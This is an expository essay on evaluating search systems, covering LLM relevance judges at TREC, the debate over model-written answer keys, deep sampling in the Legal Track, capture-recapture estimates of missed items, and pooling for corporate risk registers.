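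Upadhyay and colleagues provide only weak evidence that human correction of the model's work is useless. They took the fully manual ranking as the standard, found that filtering and post-editing came no closer to it than UMBRELA did alone, and concluded that involving people in these ways added cost without a tangible gain. But UMBRELA had judged the same 27 topics as the fully manual assessors, whereas the assisted assessors had judged other topics. Some runs do better on some topics than on others, so using different topics lowers the correlation between rankings however good the judgments are. This put the assisted methods at a disadvantage in the comparison.

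Post-editing raised the agreement between UMBRELA and people on individual topics. But the assessors could see the model's grades and may have been reluctant to change them. Filtering has a different weakness, which is that no person sees the passages the model wrongly rejects.

UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. On the fully manual topics, it gave one of the two highest grades to an average of 110 passages per topic, compared with 84 for the assessors. For a question about Marius, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage of clues that described him accurately but didn't name him. The assessor marked it not relevant. UMBRELA also accepted advice on recycling batteries and light bulbs as an answer to a question about disposing of electronic devices, and the assessor did not. Assessors were less often the more lenient judges, but during post-editing they raised 75 passages from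 grade 1 to grade 3.

Lenient judging does little harm to a ranking of runs if it benefits them all about equally. It matters more when counting relevant items, because it enlarges the gold standard and changes every recall figure calculated from it.

### Soboroff's case against model judges

Soboroff was a co-author of the UMBRELA study, but in his own paper he advises against having a model write the answer key. His argument has four steps:

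1. Searching and judging are the same task. A search system predicts which documents are relevant to a topic, and so does an assessor. One could even treat a system's output as the truth and score the assessor against it.
2. An evaluation measures agreement with the answer key. A ranking that puts every accepted document ahead of every rejected one gets the highest possible score, and no other ranking can beat it.
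3. A system that is better than the judge therefore loses points wherever it is right and the judge is wrong.
4. If a model writes the key, that model becomes the ceiling. And if the model really were the best judge of relevance, one would use it as the search system.

Suppose the person who wrote a topic would accept exactly ten documents, and a model judging the pool accepts eight of these and two others. A system that returns the ten documents the person would accept has a precision of 80% under the model's judgments. A second system, which uses the same model to choose its results, returns the ten documents the model accepted and scores 100%. Under the person's own judgments, the two scores would be reversed.

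Soboroff worries that, because developers build search systems with the same advanced models that would judge them, a system's improvement on the judging model would be marked as a mistake. He also worries that a better new model will score lower than its predecessor, because it will disagree with the predecessor's judgments.

Soboroff says that steps 2 and 3 also apply to human judges. Assessors make mistakes, and a system that corrected them would lose points. He accepts a human ceiling because search systems exist to extend people's ability to understand information, so human performance is the target. This is most convincing when the assessor wrote the topic and so decides what would answer it, and less convincing for a query from a log, where the assessor also has to guess what would answer it.

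### Replies to the ceiling argument

Soboroff's warning is about systems that outperform the judge. Upadhyay and colleagues mention his objections and reply that they will settle the question with data. The correlations they report are high, but they show how UMBRELA ranks the 2024 systems on average. A high correlation across 77 runs is compatible with an unfair result for the best one or two.

One answer to step 4 is that a model can be affordable as a judge and still be far too expensive to run over the whole collection. Judging each of the track's 113.5 million passages for all 301 topics would take about 34 billion decisions, whereas UMBRELA judged about 108,000. The model also judges passages pooled from many systems, and perhaps no single system retrieved them all. Soboroff regards the cost as an engineering problem that better hardware and smaller models will probably solve. Developers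 can already avoid part of it by running an expensive model on only the first hundred or so results of a cheaper search.

Soboroff allows an exception for a judge that has more information about relevance than the systems it judges. In 2007, Stefan Büttcher and colleagues trained a program on TREC's human judgments and used it to label documents that nobody had judged. Its training data included which documents people had judged relevant for the same topics, information the competing systems lacked. The highest performance it could measure was therefore above theirs, at least until a later system could do better even without that information.

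He also sees other uses for models, such as checking an assessor's work for slips. The model shouldn't be used simply to ask whether the assessor meant to choose another grade, because people tend to trust computers more than they should.

### Models judging their own kind

The WaterlooClarke group tested the danger in the 2024 RAG track. It took documents from the pool and had a language model, prompted to act as a relevance judge, rank them. According to Otero and Parapar, this run came 5th under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human assessors' judgments.

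Kendall's tau barely changes in such a case. If one run moves past 23 others and the rest stay in order, 23 of the 2,926 pairs switch order, which lowers tau by less than 0.02. An organizer who looked only at the correlation would not notice the move.

Takehi and Sakai (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments*, therefore report the largest fall of any system along with tau. They had the open model Llama-3.1-70B judge four existing TREC collections without human help:

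| Collection | Systems | Tau with the human ranking | Largest fall in rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-7 | 103 | 0.861 | 42 places |
| TREC-8 | 131 | 0.788 | 99 places |
| Robust 2004 | 110 | 0.948 | 22 places |
| TREC-COVID | 126 | 0.950 | 19 places |

On TREC-8, changing the prompt raised tau to as high as 0.871, but at least one system still fell 75 places in the ranking. The first two rows use mean average precision and the last two use nDCG, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Even so, a model judge that does well on one collection may not do well on the next.

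Several other studies describe ways model judges might make the same errors. Otero and Parapar cite work by Krisztian Balog and colleagues showing that model judges can favor neural rankers. Marwah Alaofi and colleagues found that models often wrongly accepted passages that contained the words of the query. Maik Fröbe and colleagues reported in 2025 that models from different companies agree with one another more than with people. A second model is therefore a weaker check than a second person. Averaging over topics doesn't remove such errors, because they recur from topic to topic and help the same systems each time.

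### Dividing the work between people and models

One compromise is LARA, which Voorhees and Soboroff helped develop and Takehi and Sakai describe. People judge the documents the model is least certain about, and the model labels the rest. The model gives each document a probability for every grade, and the margin is the difference between the two highest. A document with a 55% probability of being relevant and 45% of being irrelevant has a margin of 10 points, so people judge it before one at 90% and 10%, which has a margin of 80.

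The model's probabilities may be wrong, so LARA corrects them as human judgments come in. Suppose the model gives some documents a 55% chance of relevance, but people find only 20% of them relevant. LARA then treats such documents as probably irrelevant and sends people other documents, about which the corrected model is less sure. This continues until the budget for human judgments runs out.

In a test on TREC-8, Takehi and Sakai compared LARA with ordinary pooling by people for the same number of human judgments:

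| Human judgments | Pooling by people alone, tau | Largest fall | LARA, tau | Largest fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 | 0.547 | 95 | 0.845 | 82 |
| About 5,400 | 0.882 | 22 | 0.904 | 20 |
| About 43,400 | 0.982 | 6 | 0.977 | 9 |

The model helps a lot when people can judge only three or four documents per topic, but it no longer helps once they judge half the pool. The correlation at 170 judgments is also much less reliable than it looks, because at least one system still falls 82 places.

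Hybrid pooling divides the work by rank instead. Otero and Parapar simulated this on three TREC collections, using people's judgments for the top three documents from each run and labels from Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for those ranked 4 to 10. People thus judge the documents that affect scores most, and their judgments can also teach the model what counts as relevant for each topic.

For every pair of runs, they checked whether the hybrid and official judgments led to the same conclusion about whether the two runs differed significantly. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which summarizes the agreement, is 1 if all the conclusions match and about 0 if they match no better than chance.

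| Who labeled ranks 4 to 10 | Deep learning 2019 | Deep learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Model without examples | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Model with two relevant examples | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Model with a description of relevance | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

For the last row, the model read all the documents that people had judged for a topic and wrote a description of what made them relevant or not. It then judged new documents by that description.

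Without guidance, the model's labels made the evaluation worse on all three collections than leaving the documents unjudged. With guidance from people's judgments, they improved it considerably on the two deep learning collections, which consist of short passages. This fits Soboroff's exception for judges with privileged knowledge. On TREC-8, which has full news articles, no version matched the shallow human pool. A larger model might do better there, but the result shows that filling gaps in a pool with model labels does not always improve the evaluation. Label quality for a single query could also vary substantially from one random example to another.

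### Giving the model a full topic statement

Human assessors at TREC traditionally have a topic's description and narrative as well as its title, whereas model judges such as UMBRELA often get only the query. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, tested whether this contributes to their leniency. The topics of the 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks are bare queries from Bing, so the researchers had models write the missing parts. Four open models then judged the documents. This is the share they accepted:

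| Judge and topic statement | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Models, query only | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Models, query with description and narrative | 59.8% | 51.0% |
| NIST's assessors | 44.3% | 31.7% |

The fuller statement removed about 40% of the excess over the human figure in each year. With it, the four models also agreed more with one another. In a leave-out-uniques test by group, rankings based on the full statements were slightly more stable than those based on queries alone, which is consistent with the idea that an excess of relevant documents makes a collection less reusable.

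To measure agreement with people, Keller and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance. If *p* is the share of documents on which two judges agree and *e* the share on which they would agree by chance, then:

kappa = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

Two judges who each accept half of the documents at random agree on 50% of them. If they actually agree on 70%, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

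Given only the query, the model gpt-oss-120b had a kappa of 0.41 with the assessors on the 2019 topics and 0.39 on the 2020 topics. The best model-written statements raised both figures to 0.46, but the models had written them from the query and examples of documents that people had already accepted and rejected. Statements written from the query alone gave 0.37 and 0.40, which is no real improvement. Much of the gain in agreement therefore seems to come from the human judgments used to write the statements.

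People wrote full statements for the topics of the 2004 robust track. The same model reached a kappa of 0.56 with these statements, and 0.44 with the best ones it wrote itself. A model-written narrative can partly make up for a missing one, but on this evidence organizers who can reach a topic's author should ask that person to write it.

### Model judges in TREC 2025 and 2026

The 2025 RAG track gave people and models more detailed instructions. Its topics were several sentences long, and GPT-4.1 models split each one into a list of aspects, which people reviewed and edited. The aspects of a topic about the influence of sports on society included athletes' pay, inclusion and business interests. A passage received grade 2 if it dealt with one aspect, grade 3 for two or three, and grade 4 for four or more. The model judges received the same list of aspects as NIST's assessors.

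GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Thinking 32B and two versions of GPT-OSS judged together. On the 22 topics that people also judged, Upadhyay and colleagues again found that the models' judgments and people's judgments gave highly correlated rankings of runs, with much more variation on single topics. The overlap between judges and contestants that worries Soboroff was present here too, because the organizers' own reference pipeline used the ranking model RankQwen3-32B and another Qwen3 model was among the judges.

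Language models are now also used to judge generated text. In the 2025 DRAGUN track, systems wrote questions that a reader should ask about the trustworthiness of a news article, then wrote a report to answer such questions. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) compares a model's scores for these outputs with scores based on human judgments. The model's prompt contained the assessors' instructions and some human-labeled examples. Tau was 0.872 for the 26 runs that wrote reports but only 0.678 for the 33 that wrote questions, where the model's scores reversed the human ordering of about one pair of runs in six.

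NIST now treats automated judging as a research problem. Groups in the 2025 RAG track could submit relevance judgments as well as searches. For 2026, Soboroff and Awad announced a track called AutoJudge, in which researchers can test automated and partly automated ways of assessing the text that systems generate for other tracks.

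## Estimating how much the pool missed

Even good judges see only the documents they are given. Organizers can choose more carefully which documents to judge, or they can judge a random sample of the collection and estimate how many relevant documents are missing. If there is no collection to sample from, they can estimate this number from the overlap between two separate searches.

### Letting the assessor search

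In ordinary pooling, the assessor reads what the systems returned. Cormack, Palmer and Clarke (1998), in *Efficient Construction of Large Test Collections*, gave the assessor a search engine instead. In their method, called interactive searching and judging, one person enters a query, marks the relevant results, revises the query based on what they have read, and repeats this until new queries stop finding relevant documents.

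A group of assessors did this for the topics of one TREC year in just over 13 person-days. Judging an ordinary TREC pool took about 75 person-days, since each of the 50 topics had about 1,460 documents and an assessor judged about two a minute. The group's judgments were about as good for ranking systems. The group saved time because it didn't have to read the irrelevant documents that weak runs contribute to a pool.

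The drawback is that the search misses some relevant documents, and which ones it misses depends on one person's ideas and one search engine. The searcher also stops for much the same reasons as the overconfident lawyers in Blair and Maron's study.

Joho and Sanderson (2003), in *Sheffield and Terabyte-Scale Test Collections*, used old TREC submissions to test whether the method works for different searchers and systems. They needed a way to judge a collection of 94 million web pages that took little effort. They checked whether the new judgments revealed the same significant differences between search systems as an ideal collection would. Precision here is the share of reported differences that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that the new judgments reveal. The method worked well for 15 of 17 searcher-system pairs. Joho and Sanderson had not yet measured how much the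 judgments favor systems similar to the one the searcher used.

Using several systems reduces that danger. TREC's 2002 filtering track needed judgments before the contest began, because the competing systems could look up the judgment for each document they chose to show the user. Soboroff reports that assessors spent a week judging documents suggested by seven retrieval and classification systems, each of which learned from the judgments so far. When the organizers later sampled the contestants' results, they found relatively few new relevant documents, mostly on topics that already had many.

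### Move-to-front pooling

Cormack and colleagues also proposed a method that keeps the runs but changes the order of judging. For each topic, it works as follows:

1. Give every run the same priority.
2. Pick the run with the highest priority, or one of them at random if several are tied.
3. Judge the highest-ranked document in that run that has no judgment yet.
4. If the document is relevant, give the run the maximum priority. If not, lower the run's priority.
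5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

In the earlier example, system A returned d1, d2, d3 and d4, B returned d2, d5, d1 and d6, and C returned d7, d3, d2 and d8. The assessor would judge d1, d2, d5 and d7 relevant. If all three systems start at the maximum priority and ties go in alphabetical order, A goes first. It supplies d1 and d2, which are relevant, and then d3, which is not, so A's priority drops. B is next. Its d2 and d1 have already been judged, so it supplies d5, which is relevant, and d6, which is not. C now has the highest priority and supplies d7. The assessor has found all four relevant documents after six judgments instead of eight.

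The saving grows with the size of the pool. In tests on TREC data, judging a tenth of the pool produced almost the same ranking of runs as judging all of it. A "global" version, which also shifts effort toward the topics that are yielding the largest number of relevant documents, appeared to work even better.

Choosing the next run to judge from is like choosing among slot machines that pay out at unknown rates, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. Losada and his co-workers treat each run as a machine. Judging its top unjudged document is one play, and a relevant document is a win. The assessor has to balance drawing from the run that has done best so far against trying others that might do better. Of the many rules researchers have tested for this, none is best on every collection. In one comparison of six methods on six collections, move-to-front was the most robust.

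Voorhees, in *On Building Fair and Reusable Test Collections using Bandit Techniques*, objects that most of these methods aim to find as many relevant documents as possible, which is not necessarily fair to every run. In the small example, C's turn came last, so if the budget had run out after five judgments, nobody would have judged d7, and C's precision would have been 25% instead of 50%.

Assessors also need to know when they can stop. In the 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks, one condition for stopping was that the number of judged documents exceeded twice the estimated number of relevant ones by more than 100. With an estimate of 60 relevant documents, assessors met this condition once they had judged more than 220. But move-to-front and bandit methods select documents that are more likely than most to be relevant, so a random sample gives a better estimate of the share of relevant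 documents in the rest of the collection.

### Weighting a random sample

Sampling uniformly from the whole collection doesn't work, as TREC (2007) explained in that year's Legal Track guidelines. If 700 of 7 million documents are relevant and assessors can judge 1,000, the sample will most likely contain no relevant documents, which gives an estimate of zero. If it contains one, the estimate is 7,000, ten times the true number.

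A compromise between such a sample and an ordinary pool is to give each document a known chance of selection that is higher for documents near the top of the runs. A relevant document with one chance in four of selection then stands for four, itself and three others like it that the draw passed over. If *p* is a document's chance of selection, the estimate is:

estimated number of relevant documents = sum of 1/*p* over the judged documents that are relevant

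Each relevant document adds 1/*p* to the sum with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, so on average it adds *p* × 1/*p* = 1. The estimate from a single draw can be far off, but the average over many draws would approach the true number, provided that every document has some chance of selection.

The guidelines contain a small example. A collection has 100 documents, and two runs return five each. Run 1 consists of d1, d2, d4, d6 and d8, and run 2 of d2, d3, d5, d7 and d4. Assessors can judge five documents from the pool and one from outside it. Each pooled document's chance of selection is 1.6 divided by its best rank in either run, up to a maximum of 1. The organizers chose 1.6 because the chances then add up to five:

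| Document | Best rank | Chance of selection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 1 | 1.00 | Judged, not relevant |
| d2 | 1 | 1.00 | Judged, relevant |
| d3 | 2 | 0.80 | Judged, not relevant |
| d4 | 3 | 0.53 | Not drawn |
| d5 | 3 | 0.53 | Judged, relevant |
| d6 | 4 | 0.40 | Not drawn |
| d7 | 4 | 0.40 | Judged, not relevant |
| d8 | 5 | 0.32 | Not drawn |

The estimated number of relevant documents is 1/1.00 + 1/0.53, or about 2.9. Run 1 has only d2 in its top three documents, so its estimated recall at that depth is 1/2.9, or 35%. Run 2 has both d2 and d5. Their weights add up to 2.9, but one of the run's top three is known to be irrelevant, so TREC caps the total at 2, which gives an estimated recall of 70%.

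The sixth document judged was d51, one of the 92 outside the pool, and the assessor found it not relevant. Because its chance of selection was 1/92, a relevant judgment would have counted as 92 relevant documents and raised the estimate from 2.9 to 94.9.

### Deep sampling in the TREC Legal Track

The Legal Track, which began in 2006, simulated the stage of an American lawsuit in which one side must hand over all its documents on some subject. Recall is especially important in that task, but ordinary pools were too shallow to measure it. The collection held about 6.9 million records made public through litigation against tobacco companies. By one estimate, assessors in the first year judged less than 20% of the relevant documents. The organizers therefore began sampling from much deeper pools in 2007.

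*Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) describes the second year of this. Ten teams submitted 64 runs, each with up to 100,000 documents per topic. The pools held between 619,000 and 1.6 million documents each, and reading even the smallest at the assessors' usual pace of 21.5 documents an hour would have taken more than 28,000 hours. The assessors, mostly law students, judged about 500 documents for most topics.

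Every document that any run ranked in its top five was certain to enter the sample. For the others, the chance of selection was

*p* = 0.00005 + *C* / best rank

up to a maximum of 1, where *C* depended on the topic and the number of judgments and lay between 1.7 and 4.4. With *C* at 3, a document at rank 30 had about one chance in ten, and one at rank 50,000 about one in 9,000.

From these samples, Oard and colleagues estimated that a topic had 82,403 relevant documents on average, with a range from 110 to 658,399. The previous year's average was 16,904. One explanation they mention is that topic writers had previously kept requests narrow because they expected shallow pools.

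For each topic, lawyers had also played the two sides in a negotiation over a Boolean query, which retrieves documents containing a specified combination of words. The organizers could estimate what each stage of the bargaining did to recall:

| Query | Documents retrieved | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant's proposal | 3,180 | 41% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's reply | 219,606 | 23% | 43% |
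| First agreed version | 93,190 | 24% | 33% |
| Final version | 40,402 | 28% | 24% |

The final query's recall averaged 24%, close to the previous year's 22% and to the 20% that Blair and Maron had estimated for a real lawsuit. It ranged from 0.1% on one topic to 88% on another. A University of Waterloo run that returned the same number of documents per topic as the final query had 33% recall and higher precision.

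These averages are more trustworthy than the estimates for single topics. If an assessor wrongly accepts a document that had a 1 in 9,000 chance of being selected, the estimate for that topic rises by 9,000 documents. Assessors often disagreed about relevance. When the organizers mixed some previously judged documents into the work of new assessors, the new assessors accepted only 66 of 116 documents that had earlier counted as relevant and 22 of 120 that had not. Seven topics had estimates from both 2007 and 2008. The estimate for one rose from 83 relevant documents to 36,821, and the estimate for another fell from 13,988 to 831. Deeper pools, different runs, differences between assessors and chance in the sampling may explain part of these changes.

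Even these pools were limited in depth. Between ranks 75,001 and 100,000, more than a tenth of the documents in a typical run were still relevant, so the runs would probably have found more at greater depth. To check for relevant documents outside the pools, the organizers randomly sampled documents that no run had returned. They excluded one topic because its judgments looked suspicious. For the other 25 topics, assessors judged 889 of the sampled documents and found eight relevant, or about 1%.

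Some 5 to 6 million documents lay outside each pool, so 1% of them would be roughly 50,000 more relevant documents per topic. The estimated average inside the pools, for the same topics, was about 60,000, so the pools would contain little more than half of the total. But the eight acceptances may have been mistakes, in which case the pools could have contained nearly all of the relevant documents. Oard and colleagues looked again at the one document that an assessor had called highly relevant, and it did not appear relevant to them. Neither had any of the three accepted in the same way in 2007. When relevant documents are this rare, an assessor error rate of 1% is enough to make the estimate useless.

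### Estimating a total from the overlap of two searches

Random sampling requires a complete collection to draw from, and there is no complete list of the defects in a software design or the hazards of a weapons system. Capture-recapture needs only the lists that two searches produced, such as hazard logs (safety engineers' lists of known hazards) kept by two teams.

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch have marks. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the population.

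The same reasoning works for two searches. Let *N* be the unknown total, *N*₁ and *N*₂ the numbers of correct items that the two searches found, and *N*₁₂ the number that both found. The first search found a share *N*₁/*N* of everything. If the searches are independent, it found the same share of the second search's items:

*N*₁₂ / *N*₂ = *N*₁ / *N*

Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

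Say two assistants search the historian's archive for letters about the bridge. One finds 40 and the other finds 30, with 24 in common. The first assistant has found 24 of the second's 30 letters, or 80%. If the first assistant's 40 letters are also 80% of all the letters about the bridge, the total is 50. Together the assistants have found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46, so they have missed about four.

### Why shared blind spots make the estimate too low

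Independence requires more than keeping the searchers apart. Suppose there are 100 items, 50 easy and 50 hard. Each of two searchers finds any easy item with probability 0.8 and any hard one with probability 0.2, and they never communicate. Each can expect to find 40 easy items and 10 hard ones, or 50 in all. Both find an easy item with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and a hard one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they share 32 easy items and 2 hard ones, or 34. The estimate is:

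50 × 50 / 34 = 73.5

The true total is 100. The two lists together contain 50 + 50 − 34 = 66 items, so 34 are missing, but the formula gives an estimate of only seven or eight. Using it to estimate pool coverage would give 90% instead of the true 66%.

The formula fails because it assumes that a large overlap means the searchers have found nearly everything. Here the overlap is large because both searchers find the same easy items, and 32 of the 34 items that neither found are hard.

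In general, let *p* and *q* be the chances that the first and second searcher find a given item. The expected overlap is *N* times the average of *p* × *q*, and that average equals the product of the two separate averages plus the covariance of *p* and *q*. The covariance is positive if items that are easy for one searcher tend to be easy for the other. Ignoring chance variation:

estimate = *N* × (average *p* × average *q*) / (average *p* × average *q* + covariance)

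In the example, both averages are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.09, so the estimate is again 100 × 0.25 / 0.34 = 73.5. If either searcher has the same probability of finding each item, the covariance is zero and the estimate is right, however much the other searcher's probabilities vary between items.

The worst case is an item that neither searcher could ever find. If neither can find 40 of the 100 items, and each finds the other 60 with probability 0.8, each finds 48 and they share 38.4. The estimate is then 60, and the two lists contain no evidence of the other 40. Search engines that all rely on a topic's title words have roughly this problem with relevant documents that don't contain those words.

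The estimate can also be too high. Suppose one searcher finds 80% of the first 50 items and 20% of the other 50, while a second searcher does the reverse. Each still finds 50, but they share only 16, so the estimate is 156. Their joint list has 84 items, compared with 66 if both had the same strengths. An organizer who recruits searchers with opposite strengths therefore gets a more complete pool but an estimate that is too high.

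### Literature searches

Medical reviewers try to find every trial of a treatment, so they have reason to ask how many they have missed. In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature*, Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) tried the method on one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*. They searched the Medline database for reports of randomized controlled trials published there between January 1984 and October 1994, and separately searched the same issues by hand.

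With small numbers the simple formula is biased, and it gives no answer at all if the searches share nothing. Spoor and colleagues therefore also used a version by the statistician Douglas Chapman:

*N* = (*N*₁ + 1) × (*N*₂ + 1) / (*N*₁₂ + 1) − 1

Both formulas gave an estimate of 160 trial reports, with a 95% confidence interval from 158 to 164. Together, the two searches had therefore missed about two reports, and probably no more than six.

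It is fairly plausible that the two searches missed articles independently, because they missed them for different reasons. The hand searchers overlooked articles through human error, whereas the Medline search missed some articles because Medline lacked a suitable index term and others because their abstracts did not describe the study design. But a tired hand searcher might also overlook a report with an unclear abstract. Spoor and colleagues warn that the estimate is too low if an article found by hand is more likely to turn up in Medline as well, and they had no complete list of articles to check the estimate against.

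Their narrow interval allows for chance but not for this kind of dependence. In the example with easy and hard items, Chapman's formula and its variance formula give an estimated total of 73 and a 95% interval from 66 to 81, well below the true total of 100.

Spoor and colleagues nevertheless recommended the technique for all systematic literature searches. They pointed to log-linear models for data with known dependence. These models can include a term for the tendency of two sources to find the same items.

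### Software inspections

In a software inspection, several people read the same document and note its defects, and the team then decides whether to inspect it again. Asking the inspectors what share of the defects they think they have found can work surprisingly well. In an earlier study by Khaled El Emam and colleagues, these estimates had a median relative error of zero. This means that overestimates and underestimates balanced, but individual estimates could still have been far off. A team that relies on opinion alone also finds it harder to explain its decision.

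Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested whether overlap gives a sound estimate. They used data from real inspections of requirements documents and compared the estimates with the actual number of defects. Each inspector corresponds to one trapping day, and each defect to an animal. They compared four models of the chance that an inspector finds a defect:

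| Model | Do defects differ in difficulty? | Do inspectors differ in ability? |
|---|---|---|
| M0 | No | No |
| Mt | No | Yes |
| Mh | Yes | No |
| Mth | Yes | Yes |

The formula for two searches belongs to model Mt, which allows one searcher to be better than the other but treats all items as equally hard to find. In model Mth, an inspector's chance of finding a given defect is the inspector's ability multiplied by the ease of finding that defect.

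The estimates tended to be too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be substantially too low. Briand and colleagues recommended the model Mh, which assumes that some defects are harder to find than others, with the jackknife estimator.

The jackknife uses the number of unique finds. If many items have turned up only once, there are probably others that have not turned up at all. In its simplest form, with *k* searchers, *D* different items found and *U* unique finds among them, the estimate is:

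*N* = *D* + *U* × (*k* − 1) / *k*

Here is what it gives for the 100 easy and hard items as more searchers of the same kind join in:

| Searchers | Items found | Unique finds | Jackknife estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 32 | 82 |
| 3 | 74 | 24 | 90 |
| 4 | 79 | 22 | 96 |

With two searchers, the jackknife is already closer to the true value of 100 than the simple formula's 73.5, and with four it is nearly right. But it doesn't settle at the true value, and with six it would give 103. The example also has only two levels of difficulty, and each searcher has at least a one in five chance of finding any given item, whereas real defects can be much harder to find.

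Briand and colleagues also tried to correct the estimates by using the errors in estimates from earlier inspections. A team whose past estimates had been a fifth too low would raise the next one accordingly. Briand and colleagues identified theoretical limits to this approach, and their data confirmed those limits. The approach also requires past inspections for which the true number of defects eventually became known.

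## Pooling applied to risk registers

Companies often list their risks in a meeting, starting from a blank spreadsheet. Leidner (2015), in *Computer-Supported Risk Identification for the Holistic Management of Risks*, expected such lists to contain only the more obvious risks, and said that companies often copy the risk lists in their US regulatory filings from competitors. Leidner, then a director of research at the news and financial data company Thomson Reuters, wanted software to search large text collections for risks that nobody in the meeting would think of.

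Leidner defines a risk as a possible future event or situation with harmful consequences, and a risk register as the comprehensive set of risks that a company or other entity faces. The simplest register is a list of risk types, which for his fictional publisher, Acme Inc., are office fire, cash flow, litigation and demand. A fuller version adds each risk's likelihood and its impact, meaning the damage if it happens.

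He judges a register by its comprehensiveness, currency, correctness and cost. A comprehensive register lists all or most of the risks the company faces, and a current one lists them well before they materialize. In a correct register, the evidence supports each entry. If two registers are otherwise equal, the cheaper one is better.

Leidner measures correctness by precision, which he describes as "the percentage of correct risks that are also present in the risk register". Taken literally, this is recall, because it divides by the number of risks the company faces, whereas precision divides by the number of entries in the register. If a company faces 40 risks and its register has ten entries, eight of them correct, precision is 80% and recall is 20%. Leidner's wording gives 20%, but he probably meant precision, since he deals with missing risks under comprehensiveness.

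Measuring comprehensiveness requires knowing how many risks a company actually faces, and no source provides that number. Leidner proposes pooling as a workaround and cites TREC as the precedent. Several groups would build systems that use different methods, and human judges would review the combined risk registers those systems produce for the same company. He gives the proposal one paragraph and does not explain how to recognize duplicates or how many systems would be enough.

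### A system that writes registers from news

Leidner's own system grew out of earlier work with Frank Schilder. *Hunting for the Black Swan* (Leidner and Schilder, 2010) describes a program that collected names of risks from the web by searching for phrases that often come before a risk, as "financial risks such as" comes before "bankruptcy". The program put each new name into the same pattern and searched again, so "faulty components such as" could lead to "brakes". It filtered out mistakes by checking whether a candidate also occurred in sentences about risks. Starting from 12 names, one run produced a taxonomy with 280 specific risks.

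The 2015 system searches a news archive for sentences that mention both a company and a risk from the taxonomy. Some matches describe a risk to the company, such as "Microsoft are facing a fine", but others are accidental, such as a sentence in which Bill Gates of Microsoft says he feels fine. A classifier trained on sentences labeled by people filters out the accidental matches. The remaining risks for each company form its register, which an analyst can then review.

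Leidner's main example is the risk of civil unrest for Starbucks. The system listed it because student protesters had used one of the company's cafés as a base to organize a demonstration. He thought it unlikely that anyone in a boardroom meeting would have come up with it.

### No pooled evaluation so far

Leidner reports no pooled evaluation of this system. A patent application for it, *Risk Identification and Risk Register Generation System and Engine* (2017), repeats the proposal almost word for word, again without results. The application does give an F1 score of about 80% for the classifier. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Recall here is the share of the relevant company-risk pairs in labeled sentences that the classifier accepted, so missing a risk that no sentence mentions does not lower it.

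Later risk-mining studies also evaluated something narrower than whether a register was complete. In *A Framework for Mining Enterprise Risk*, Dasgupta (2016) had management experts annotate risk descriptions from one organization. In *A Consolidated System for Robust Multi-Document Entity Risk Extraction and Taxonomy Augmentation*, Ekmekci, Hagerman and Howald (2019) asked experts which of two text extracts they preferred. In *Modeling and Detecting Company Risks from News*, Pei, Vadlamannati and colleagues (2025) had annotators with finance experience label 666 Bloomberg News articles for seven kinds of risk, then scored models on how well they reproduced the labels. None of these studies combined registers from independent groups and had people judge the combined list.

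The case for pooling risk registers therefore still depends on TREC's experience with documents and on how closely risks resemble documents in the ways that matter to the method.

### Independent systems

Leidner's condition that different groups should use different methods is harder to meet than it looks. Two programs that read the same news archive will both miss the risks it omits, even if their algorithms differ. Two companies that copied the same competitor's filing effectively contribute one list. A more varied pool might combine a text-mining system, a staff workshop, an insurer's checklist and a lawyer's review of the company's contracts.

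Some evidence suggests that such variety helps. *A comparison of the methods used to support risk identification* examined the methods used at one British National Health Service hospital trust. Each method identified different sources of risk, with some overlap, and none was adequate on its own.

### From a closed collection to an open class

TREC assumes that the top results of enough different systems contain most of the relevant documents. A risk register is usually unranked, so an organizer can't set a pool depth and take only the top entries from each one. Judges would have to read every entry, and a group could raise its recall by submitting thousands of them. The organizer would probably need to limit the number of entries or ask each group to rank its own.

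A deeper difference is that a document collection is fixed. An assessor with enough time could read all of it, so it contains a definite number of relevant documents, even if nobody knows that number. There is no comparable set of every possible risk to a company. The patent application calls risks "open-ended and changing". Their number depends on how finely one divides them, how likely an event must be to count, and how many years ahead one looks.

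Pool coverage, the share of all real risks that the pool contains, has no definite value until someone settles those questions. The Legal Track estimated coverage by sampling documents from outside the pool. Evaluators can't do the same for risks, even after the questions are settled, because there is no list of risks outside the pool to sample.

People have measured how well a framework covers the risks from artificial intelligence by comparing it with the union of published frameworks. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) extracts the risks listed in these frameworks and sorts them into domains and subdomains. When the first version appeared, ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported that the frameworks mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains on average and that the most thorough one mentioned 70%. MIT's computer science laboratory,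 CSAIL, described the most thorough framework as overlooking about 30% of the risks identified across all the frameworks.

That 70% is a form of pooled recall with subdomains as the items. It is a lenient measure, because a framework gets credit for a subdomain by mentioning just one risk in it, however many others it leaves out. It also excludes risks that no framework mentions.

### Deciding whether a risk is valid

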